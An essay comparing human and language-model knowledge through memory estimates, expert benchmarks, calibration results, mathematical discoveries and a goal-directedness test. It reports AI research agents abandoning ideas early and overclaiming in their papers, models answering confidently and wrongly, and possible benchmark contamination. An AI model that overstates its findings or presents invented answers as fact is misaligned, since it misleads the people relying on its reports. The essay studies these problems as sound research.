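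The usual figure for people comes from *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986), in which Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated in several ways how much information from experience a normal adult remembers. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the main method. In experiments by Landauer and others, people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music. Minutes to days later they took a test, often multiple-choice, so that even a vague memory would help. Some experiments also tested people who had never encountered the material, to find out how many answers a sensible person could guess. Landauer converted the difference in scores into bits and divided by the time spent studying. The result was close to two bits per second, whatever the material.

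A person who is awake sixteen hours a day for seventy years is awake for about 1.5 billion seconds, so two bits per second would add up to about 3 billion bits before any forgetting. Landauer also accounted for loss from long-term memory. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, report that his estimates converged on the order of a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes. The largest collection of imaginary biographies is about the same size.

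Two later estimates make Landauer's figure more plausible, although it seems absurdly small. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is that an average adult has learned 12.5 million bits about the English language, nearly all of it the meanings of words. That is about one-eightieth of Landauer's total. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) cites a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people process information at about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing, perception and memory. Someone who permanently stored information at that rate for a whole waking life would have about 15 billion bits. Landauer's figure could easily be ten times too low, but it is unlikely to be a thousand times too low unless people store a great deal that never affects what they do.

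The table applies the measurements of language models to a model with a trillion parameters, and compares the results with Landauer's billion bits.

| Experiment | Bits per parameter | Total for a trillion parameters | Multiple of Landauer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 3.6 trillion | 3,600 |
| Facts seen 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 2 trillion | 2,000 |
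| Facts seen 100 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 1 trillion | 1,000 |
| Random strings (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.8 | 800 billion | 800 |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, parameters shrunk to 4 bits (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 0.7 | 700 billion | 700 |
| Facts seen 100 times among junk (Allen-Zhu and Li) | about 0.05 | 50 billion | 50 |

The main problem with these ratios is that they divide the most that a network could hold under certain conditions by Landauer's estimate of what people actually remember. Landauer insisted on the distinction between what people remember and what they could remember in his reply to a critic, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). An upper estimate of the brain's capacity, based on the number of synapses in the cortex, is about 10 trillion bits, which is three to five times the model's capacity.

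Bits are also a poor measure of how valuable knowledge is. A page of random digits contains more bits than the laws of motion, and someone who understands those laws doesn't need to memorise the path of every ball. Landauer's experiments left out skills such as riding a bicycle. A real model must use some of its parameters for grammar and reasoning, so nobody knows how many facts a particular commercial model holds.

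Still, even in the least favourable row, the model holds fifty times as much as a person, or five times as much if Landauer's estimate was ten times too low. So it's reasonable to believe that a very large model holds more facts than any person, but not that it holds two thousand times as many.

### Tests that experts have taken

GPQA is probably the best-known knowledge test with a human baseline. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions so that a web search wouldn't reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working toward one, got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent after discounting clear mistakes. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on average. Guessing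 would have given 25 per cent. *Think Fast* (2026) says the experts reported spending anywhere from 5 minutes to more than three hours on a question.

The second group could use a search engine to read almost everything a model reads in training, but this barely helped them. Pretraining therefore improves performance on these questions more than half an hour of searching does.

Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 hard questions. GPT-4 answered 39 per cent correctly when the benchmark came out. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20. By then, Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it because so little was left to measure. LLM Reference's *GPQA* page, which collects results from elsewhere, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 96.4 per cent in a test Epoch AI ran in October.

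The human baseline is less certain for Diamond than for the full set. Diamond consists of the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. LabIndex, another site that collects results, gives an expert accuracy of 81.3 per cent on Diamond. But the questions were chosen partly because experts had answered them correctly, so we can't use this figure to predict how a new expert would do. The 65 to 74 per cent on the full set is a better guide to how specialists do on questions of this kind, though the two sets differ somewhat.

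The Virology Capabilities Test and three related tests cover practical laboratory knowledge and research problems in biology. The virology test's makers reported in 2025 that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to match their specialisms. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives newer results for 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

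| Test | People | Their score | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, 107 text-only questions | Virology experts | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Expert biologists, on questions suited to their own fields | Median below 31% | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Expert biologists, on questions suited to their own fields | Median below 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
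| World-Class Biology | Biologists with PhDs | Mean below 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The human scores look very low partly because of how the tests are scored. Each question in the first three tests presents between four and ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has six statements and the test-taker judges each one independently. Someone who judges 77 per cent of statements correctly will get about 21 per cent of the questions right, and someone who judges 91 per cent correctly will get about 57 per cent. Virologists and the best model could therefore have accuracies of 77 and 91 per cent per statement, a large gap but much smaller than the gap between their scores. This doesn't apply to World-Class Biology, where the test-taker writes an answer and a jury of three models grades it.

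All of these models are open-weight, and the strongest closed models may do better. But 172 of the 279 questions in the full virology test need images, and the text-only scores don't measure how well models answer those.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test created by the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Its 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects, and about two-fifths are mathematics. The writers of the best questions won $5,000 each. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene tombstone inscription.

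Each question writer only had to know the answers to their own questions, so the human standard here is the writers' combined knowledge. No single person could be expected to do well on all the questions. On the text-only questions, the highest model score rose from 13.4 per cent in early 2025 to 61.4 per cent in September 2026.

Part of that rise comes from the way the organisers chose the questions. They tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions that the models couldn't answer, and human reviewers narrowed these down further. The first scores were therefore low partly by design, and they understated what models knew. A later model that knew no more but made different mistakes would still have scored higher. This effect can't explain a score near 61 per cent, though, because a model has to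 know or work out a lot to answer that many questions.

### Faulty answer keys and leaked questions

Mistakes in the tests may account for some of the remaining errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 HLE physics questions and found that 16 had official answers that were physically impossible or incorrect. If that rate held throughout the exam, a system that knew everything would score about 84 per cent. It may not hold, because the reviewers picked text-only questions that required several steps of physical reasoning, where mistakes are probably more common than in factual questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) sorts the exam's defects, which include contradictory premises and missing information, into errors in the question, the answer and the worked solution.

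LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8 per cent of the questions in GPQA Diamond may be invalid. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical comparison of weak and strong models' answers to find suspicious questions, and flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it covered. On such questions, weaker models seemed to choose almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on an answer that the answer key marks as wrong. Either the key is wrong or the strong models share a mistake, and an expert in the subject would have to determine which.

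These estimates are somewhat hard to reconcile with the newest scores. Epoch's estimate implies that about 16 of the 198 questions (8 per cent) are invalid, but a model that scores 96.4 per cent disagrees with the answer key on only about seven. If so, the model must agree with the key on at least nine invalid questions. Epoch's estimate may be too high, or a flawed question may still have an answer that its writer obviously intended. The model may also have seen the key.

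This last possibility, contamination, is difficult to rule out for any test whose questions are public. The HLE paper lists models released after the exam separately, because their developers had access to the questions, and the organisers keep a private set of questions to check for contamination. Checking is much harder for outsiders. Morris and colleagues predict that developers train most modern models on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average document was in it. Benchmark questions copied widely online may be easier to detect, but private or very recent questions are still the better safeguard.

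I doubt contamination accounts for most of the models' lead over experts, since that lead shows up on several tests made by different groups. But a difference of one or two points between leading models on a public test means very little.

### An adult, an expert and all experts

Models easily outperform an educated adult. The non-experts who got 34 per cent on GPQA were far more skilled than the average adult and could use the web. Hendrycks and colleagues gave even GPT-5 nine out of ten for general knowledge. Adults know a huge amount that no model does, such as where their spare keys are and which colleague is about to resign, but people don't usually call this expertise.

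The comparison is closer when experts are tested in their own field. The results for human pathogens and molecular biology are the most relevant, because the biologists answered questions suited to their own areas. The best models scored nearly twice the human median. A good model now probably beats a typical specialist in these fields on short written questions with agreed answers, which is much stronger performance than the common picture of a model that knows a little about everything would suggest.

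But such questions are a rather artificial sample of what an expert knows. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual test as a set of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that an expert can do within several hours. It argues that this format is obsolete because models are now too good at such tasks. To find tasks that humans still do better, testers have to include pictures, much longer projects or work that is hard to grade. A specialist spends most of the week on these things. She may have forgotten the answer to an exam question because she can look it up, but remember which laboratory's results never replicate.

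All experts together still know more than any model. HLE's contributors could collectively answer essentially the whole exam, apart from the faulty questions, while the leading model in September missed almost two-fifths of the text-only part. This is the hardest of the three comparisons and the least natural, since no person could pass it either. It matters mainly because people switch between the three without noticing. "Models know more than any expert" can mean that a model beats a virologist at virology, or that it beats her at virology, tax law and medieval history combined, which became true years earlier.

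The HLE paper warns that a high score wouldn't by itself suggest "autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence", since the exam consists of structured problems with known answers. It doesn't test whether models can produce answers that nobody knew.

### Confident wrong answers

An expert who doesn't know something can usually say so, but a language model can continue a sentence about an obscure person as fluently as one about Napoleon. Researchers call invented answers hallucinations. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right.

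HLE's organisers measured calibration by asking models to state their confidence with each answer, then combining the gaps between stated confidence and actual accuracy into a single error figure. A model that always claimed 90 per cent confidence and was right 20 per cent of the time would have an error of 70. GPT-4o's error was 89, which is nearly as bad as possible, and GPT-5's was 50. These figures probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary use, at least for the older models, because the organisers deliberately kept questions that models got wrong, and a test made up of past mistakes would make a person seem overconfident too.

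Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis made wrong answers costly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has 6,000 questions and works roughly like this:

index = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

Declining to answer a question does not change a model's score. A model that answers every question and gets half of them right scores 0. When the test came out, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. Someone who knew the answers to 5 per cent of the questions and said "I don't know" to the rest would have scored 5. The models answered far more than 5 per cent of the questions correctly, but their wrong answers cancelled out nearly all of the points they gained.

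*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,000 factual questions with short answers. It is a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's SimpleQA, which contained incorrect answers, repeated questions and an uneven mix of topics. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted answers that were correct.

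All of these models are at least a year old, and developers have replaced them several times. The results show that a model can combine enormous knowledge with very poor awareness of its limits, but they don't show how bad the problem is in late 2026. There are signs of improvement. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes asking successive models about Hackergame, an annual computer security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones from 2023. By April 2026, three leading models could name challenges from several consecutive years. But this is one example, and the later models may have stopped inventing names only because they had learned the real ones. They might still invent names for a contest they had never heard of.

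### Rare facts

Li, who works at Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions to measure how far a model's knowledge extends to obscure facts. The questions fall into seven levels, with the easier ones about well-known things and the harder ones about facts such as the year a little-known museum or bridge opened. Some ask for a computer scientist's field and one checkable detail, such as a paper or a co-author. Li tried to exclude questions that a model could answer by reasoning, because he wanted to test only stored facts.

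Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy in recalling these facts rose roughly with the logarithm of size, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of parameters by about the same factor. Newer models did not recall noticeably more than older ones of the same size, although smaller models have caught up quickly in reasoning. Given a researcher with 10 to 50 citations, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably identify both their field and a real piece of their work.

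That researcher's colleagues would find the question easy. This is perhaps the clearest case of ordinary experts knowing more than a model about their own field, and there are millions of such facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that a model should struggle with them, because each appears only a few times in a very large amount of training text.

Li's results are tidy partly because of his method. He dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, because he considered such questions probably ambiguous. This makes stronger models more likely to do better on the remaining questions. The general pattern doesn't depend on this filtering, since earlier work he cites by other researchers also found that larger models recall more rare facts. However, his preprint has a single author, and the exact numbers need independent checking.

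A failure to answer doesn't prove that a fact is missing, either. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't retrieve, by asking for the same fact in different ways. Some questions include the text in which the fact originally appeared, some are multiple choice, and some swap what is given and what is asked. The paper concludes that recall is the bottleneck. People have a similar problem when they can't remember an actor's name but would recognise it immediately in a list. If the paper is right, Li's scores underestimate what models store, but a fact that a model can't retrieve is not much use to a user.

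Giving the model a search tool solves much of this problem. A museum's opening date, for example, is easy to look up. But searching only works when somebody has written the fact down.

### What people seldom write down

The research assistant in the battery laboratory knew from the literature how to build a test cell, but her cells leaked. Protocols tend to leave out details such as how tightly to press a seal or what a healthy culture looks like, because their writers never put them into words or thought they were obvious. People mostly acquire this tacit knowledge by practice and by watching someone else. A model that learns from text will get it only in fragments, from troubleshooting guides, forum posts and the few methods sections that include such details.

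Benchmarks test some of those fragments. Models do well on the virology questions, which are about what goes wrong in experiments, so more practical knowledge has been written down than one might expect. But choosing the right statements about a failed experiment is different from making the next one succeed. Models can also have trouble relating instructions to physical objects. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA kit, gave models photographs and the manual, and asked which step first used each piece. In May 2026 the best models scored about 40 per cent on the task, which people seem to manage in well under half an hour.

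Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether a model's knowledge helps people in a real laboratory. They wrote that benchmarks don't measure the hands-on skills and tacit knowledge that laboratory work requires, or whether a beginner can get useful advice from a model. They randomly assigned novices to work with either language models or only the internet, and registered their analysis plan before learning who was in which group. They describe the study as the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Few people in either group completed the whole sequence of laboratory tasks, and access to models made no statistically significant difference to how many did.

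This result contrasts sharply with the benchmark scores, but it doesn't establish that the models lack the relevant knowledge. The trial tested novices who had help from mid-2025 models, not the models themselves, and today's models are considerably better. So few participants finished that the trial could also have missed a modest benefit. A novice can also fail for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. She might not notice that something has gone wrong, or might describe it too poorly for even an experienced virologist to help by phone. To separate gaps in the model's knowledge from the novice's own mistakes, researchers would need a third group with a human expert on call.

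## Whether broad knowledge leads to new discoveries

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who debated goals with Sutton, once asked a scientist he was interviewing why language models, which have memorised basically all of human knowledge, hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice links between causes and symptoms, and would sometimes see a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes the question and adds that Patel had still not heard a good answer.

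The puzzle looks different at the end of 2026 because models have settled open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. But people gave the models those problems, whereas nobody had asked for the cure in Patel's example.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

A real example like Patel's imaginary cure is from 1986, when Don Swanson, who taught at the University of Chicago's library school, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. He did no experiments but connected two sets of medical articles. One reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and vessels less prone to tighten. The other reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have viscous blood and vessels that tighten too easily. The two sets didn't cite each other, so a specialist could read everything in either field without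 coming across the idea.

If one field shows that A changes B, and another shows that B affects C, then A might affect C, even if no article mentions both. This is only a hypothesis, since A's effect on B may be too small to matter, or A may also affect C in another way that cancels out the effect through B.

The hypothesis did fairly well. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, reported that researchers at Albany Medical College had tested it on 32 patients. According to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), they randomly assigned patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with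 primary Raynaud's, which isn't caused by another disease, benefited. The trial shows that a promising treatment can go unnoticed in published research, though one small trial doesn't settle whether the treatment works.

### Why a model might miss what it knows

People miss such connections too, which is why some are left to find. Anyone with a good library could have found the fish-oil link before Swanson did. In mathematics, researchers prompted ChatGPT to search for work on problems that a specialist website listed as unsolved, and it found forgotten published solutions to at least nine of them. These human oversights make the models' record more puzzling, though, because a model may have learned from both sets of papers when no human specialist had read both.

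The economist Tyler Cowen jokingly replied in 2023 that models had probably made such discoveries and "we just haven't asked them", but by 2025 he was less sure.

Another explanation is that searching for useful combinations of facts is expensive. A model doesn't connect two facts stored in its parameters until something makes it consider them together, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. For a mathematics benchmark, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives models an offline library of 476,000 papers, which contains about 113 billion pairs. At one cent per pair, having a model consider them all once would cost more than a billion dollars, and nearly all of them would produce no discovery.

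The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, took up Patel's question in 2025 and suggested that models lack two things that human researchers have. They don't learn from experience after training, which makes them rather like people with amnesia who can't form new memories, and Gwern knew of no such person who had produced a major new idea. They also do no thinking between tasks, whereas a person's mind wanders in the shower and sometimes comes up with an idea about something else entirely. Gwern proposed a background process to fill this gap:

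1. A program picks two stored facts or passages at random.
2. It asks a language model to look for a connection that isn't obvious. The two might be analogous, contradict each other, or address the same problem in different fields.
3. It asks a model acting as critic to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. It adds the best ideas to the store and discards the rest, although developers could also train the model on them.
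5. It starts again, and can now pair the new ideas with old ones.

Because of the last step, the program only needs to combine two things at a time, since an idea that needs three facts can form in two rounds. The scheme works only if judging an idea is easier than having one, as it's easier to laugh at a pun than to think of it. Gwern guessed from the human example that the background thinking might cost up to twenty times as much as the useful work, and that a good version for language models could make each task a hundred times more expensive. Few customers would pay that for an occasional insight. Gwern also worried that a process that keeps whatever the critic scores highly will collect ideas that score well without being good.

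Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thought the problem was closer to a lack of curiosity. In an essay that Slashdot summarised, he described current models as "overly compliant helpers" that fill in the blanks between known facts. A scientist who makes a breakthrough also questions what she has learned and asks things nobody expected. (Developers can reward something like curiosity during training, but whether this gives a model motives is a separate question.)

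### Open problems in mathematics

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the disproof came up while the company was evaluating the model. In August OpenAI tried its model Astra on a batch of open problems and published ten results, including a proof that certain algebraic objects, called nonsofic groups, exist. People then gave the same problem to two models that were already available, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, and both proved it in an ordinary chat window. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, concludes that often the only barrier is asking the right question and letting the model work. However,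 the people who gave the problem to the available models already knew it was solvable, which is a large hint.

Specialists who read the August paper found its results less impressive than the headlines suggested. Some told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on these problems for at least a decade. This damages OpenAI's claim to originality, but using ideas from the literature to reach a result that nobody else had reached is quite close to what Patel was asking for. How close depends on how much of each result was already in the earlier papers.

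Most AI companies don't say how often their models fail, so it is hard to tell from their announcements how common such discoveries are. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is much more informative. Thomas Bloom, whose website catalogues more than 1,200 of Erdős's problems, chose 68 unsolved ones that he considered difficult and important. Each of five models got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

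Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total to five solved problems at a cost of more than $220,000. The cheapest successful attempts at the five cost about $1,600 altogether, less than one per cent of that. Nearly all the money went on attempts that failed or on solving the same problems again. This supports the idea that discovery requires a lot of search, and that most of the cost comes from not knowing in advance where to look. Money alone wasn't enough, because Astra made 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

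The requirement to write in Lean probably lowered the score. The May disproof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The score is also out of date as a measure of what AI can do. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released that month. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the manuscripts and warned that results without them could contain errors. The solutions to Bloom's problems are an independent reason to take the release seriously, because he chose the problems before anyone knew which ones a model would solve.

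### Proofs that few people understand

OpenAI's most famous result of the autumn concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down, in finite time. Whether this can happen is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

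The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six that were still open. The effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 at once, which exchanged 2.7 million messages over about 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes part cost millions of dollars. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company hadn't expected the model to solve any of the problems.

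Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's own tools. Buckmaster says OpenAI started only after receiving information about their work. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the work before publication, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other people's progress seems to have influenced its choice of problems.

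In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. In October, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge had found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the result is probably right, but the paper doesn't reliably explain why.

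A Lean check also establishes only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so people still have to confirm that this statement correctly expresses the real problem. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to do this for another prize problem, on the mathematical foundations of the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November they said they were satisfied that the model had proved the first half of the problem, though they didn't claim to fully understand its 1,147-page written proof. The proof extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the work had mostly lacked labour, which a company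 can now buy. Witten thinks the second half is much further off because there is no comparable earlier work to build on.

Ten days later Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, according to a note by Alpöge described in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on all 17 million lines of Lean code and found every step valid. By late November nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the statement at the start of the code is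 the Riemann hypothesis. The same was true of a stronger Navier–Stokes result that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced on the same day, whose proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

In March Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Patel that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need either a new kind of mathematics or a new link between separate areas. Such a link would be an example, at the highest level, of the connections Patel says are missing. The proof is so long and rough that mathematicians can't yet tell whether it contains a new kind of mathematics or a new link.

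These results count against part of Gwern's explanation. Astra disproved one of Bloom's problems in 15 hours of assigned work, without any background daydreaming or years of accumulated experience. A model evidently doesn't need either to discover something in mathematics. But Gwern was mainly interested in insights nobody had asked for, which a benchmark of assigned problems can't produce.

### Research without a proof-checker

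Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, since a model can try thousands of bad ideas and use Lean to reject them. Most research has no such definite test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two questions that lack one. Each came from a machine-learning paper submitted to a leading conference but not yet public, so an agent couldn't look up the findings. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built for.

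The researchers behind the original papers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. The same researchers reviewed the agent's two papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Before seeing any results, twelve of the project's collaborators had estimated the chance that the agent would produce a paper good enough for at least a "weak accept", and their median estimate was 30 per cent.

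The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken machines and surveyed the literature, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they gave up on those ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It spent its remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that what it had failed to build couldn't exist, a conclusion one reviewer called a "huge leap".

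Neither Cowen's explanation nor the cost of search can account for this failure, because people had asked the question and paid for the search, and each agent finished with more than half its budget unspent. The failure looks more like the lack of curiosity that Wolf described, since a curious researcher with four days left would probably have gone back to the idea that interested her most. But the agents may have misjudged how much they could do in the time. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent spent its whole budget in just over two days and failed in much the same way. The project's collaborators disagree about whether the underlying problem is creativity, judgement or sticking to an early conclusion.

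The experiment is also evidence about the critic in Gwern's loop. The agents regularly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. In roughly fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. So a model can criticise research fairly well without being able to use the criticism. The reviewer was never given a good paper, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised one.

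Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and the reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves, in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that the core team was known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. These biases might explain a borderline rejection, but probably not scores this low. Newer models might do better, and the team plans to test some of them.

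### Who chose the problem

The table sets out who did what in each case.

| Case | Who chose the question | Who searched | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil, 1986 | Swanson | Swanson, in published articles | Doctors, in a trial |
| Unit distances, May 2026 | Erdős posed it; OpenAI gave it to the model | An OpenAI model | Mathematicians; later a Lean check |
| Ten results, August 2026 | OpenAI, from known open problems | Astra | Lean, then specialists |
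| Bloom's 68 problems | Bloom, from Erdős's problems | Astra and four other models | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | OpenAI, from the prize list | Up to 10,000 OpenAI agents | Lean, then mathematicians |
| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | Erdős and Bloom, for the benchmark problems among them | An OpenAI model | Lean, for many of them |
| Yang–Mills, October 2026 | OpenAI, from the prize list | An OpenAI model | Lean and five physicists |
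| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Alpöge, who also chose the approach | Alpöge and Claude | Lean, run by independent mathematicians |
| Two machine-learning questions | The authors of the original papers | Agents based on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol | The original authors, for the Opus 4.8 papers |

People picked the problems in the mathematical cases, and the models still found proofs that nobody had found before, so a system can make discoveries without choosing its own problems. Choosing them was still a contribution. Erdős, Bloom and the Clay Institute had already identified questions worth answering, and rumours of other people's success led OpenAI to try the prize problems when it did. Swanson had no such list. Nobody had asked whether fish oil helps people with cold fingers, so he had to come up with the question himself.

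## How well models pursue goals they are given or must work out

The two research agents that dropped their first ideas and finished with more than half their budget unspent may have been unable to do better, or they may have had the ability and not used it. We can't tell which from their rejected papers. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, complain that benchmarks for AI agents generally mix up intelligence and agency in this way, since a completion rate depends on both. Success is ambiguous too, because a very able system can pass an easy test without trying hard.

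*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates the gap between capabilities and tendencies with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. Someone who can work out that the second option is worth $15 on average may still take the $10, so you can't tell from their skill at arithmetic which option they will pick. The paper measures such tendencies separately from capabilities, and finds that adding them improves predictions of how AI systems perform.

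### Unused ability

Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind and his collaborators designed a test to separate the two explanations (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*). The test takes place in a simulated world of blocks. The model types commands such as "measure a" or "stack a on b", and a program replies with the result. In the simplest task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The measurements have a typical error of a tenth of the block's height, so a careful model measures each block several times.

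The test has four steps:

1. The researchers ask the model for the height of a single block and nothing else. They repeat this many times and record its errors.
2. A program simulates a player that always uses this ability in the full task. It takes the true heights of the blocks, adds one of the recorded errors to each, picks the two blocks that now seem tallest, and notes how tall that tower really is. The average over 10,000 simulations is the predicted score.
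3. The program also picks two blocks at random, which gives a floor.
4. The researchers compare the towers that the model actually built with both numbers.

The formula for goal-directedness is

GD = (actual score − random score) ÷ (predicted score − random score)

where each score is an average. A GD of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A value above 1 means that the researchers misjudged what the model could do.

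For example, suppose the blocks are 8, 9 and 10 centimetres high. The possible two-block towers are 17, 18 and 19 centimetres, so random choice averages 18. When a hypothetical model A only has to measure height, it is careful enough that the simulated player practically always builds the 19-centimetre tower. In the full task, it measures each block once and builds the tallest tower 75 per cent of the time, the middle one 20 per cent and the shortest 5 per cent, for an average of 18.7. Model B measures badly even when it has nothing else to do. Its errors predict an average of 18.7, which is what it gets in the full task.

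| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Random score | 18.0 cm | 18.0 cm |
| Predicted score | 19.0 cm | 18.7 cm |
| Actual score | 18.7 cm | 18.7 cm |
| GD | 0.7 | 1.0 |

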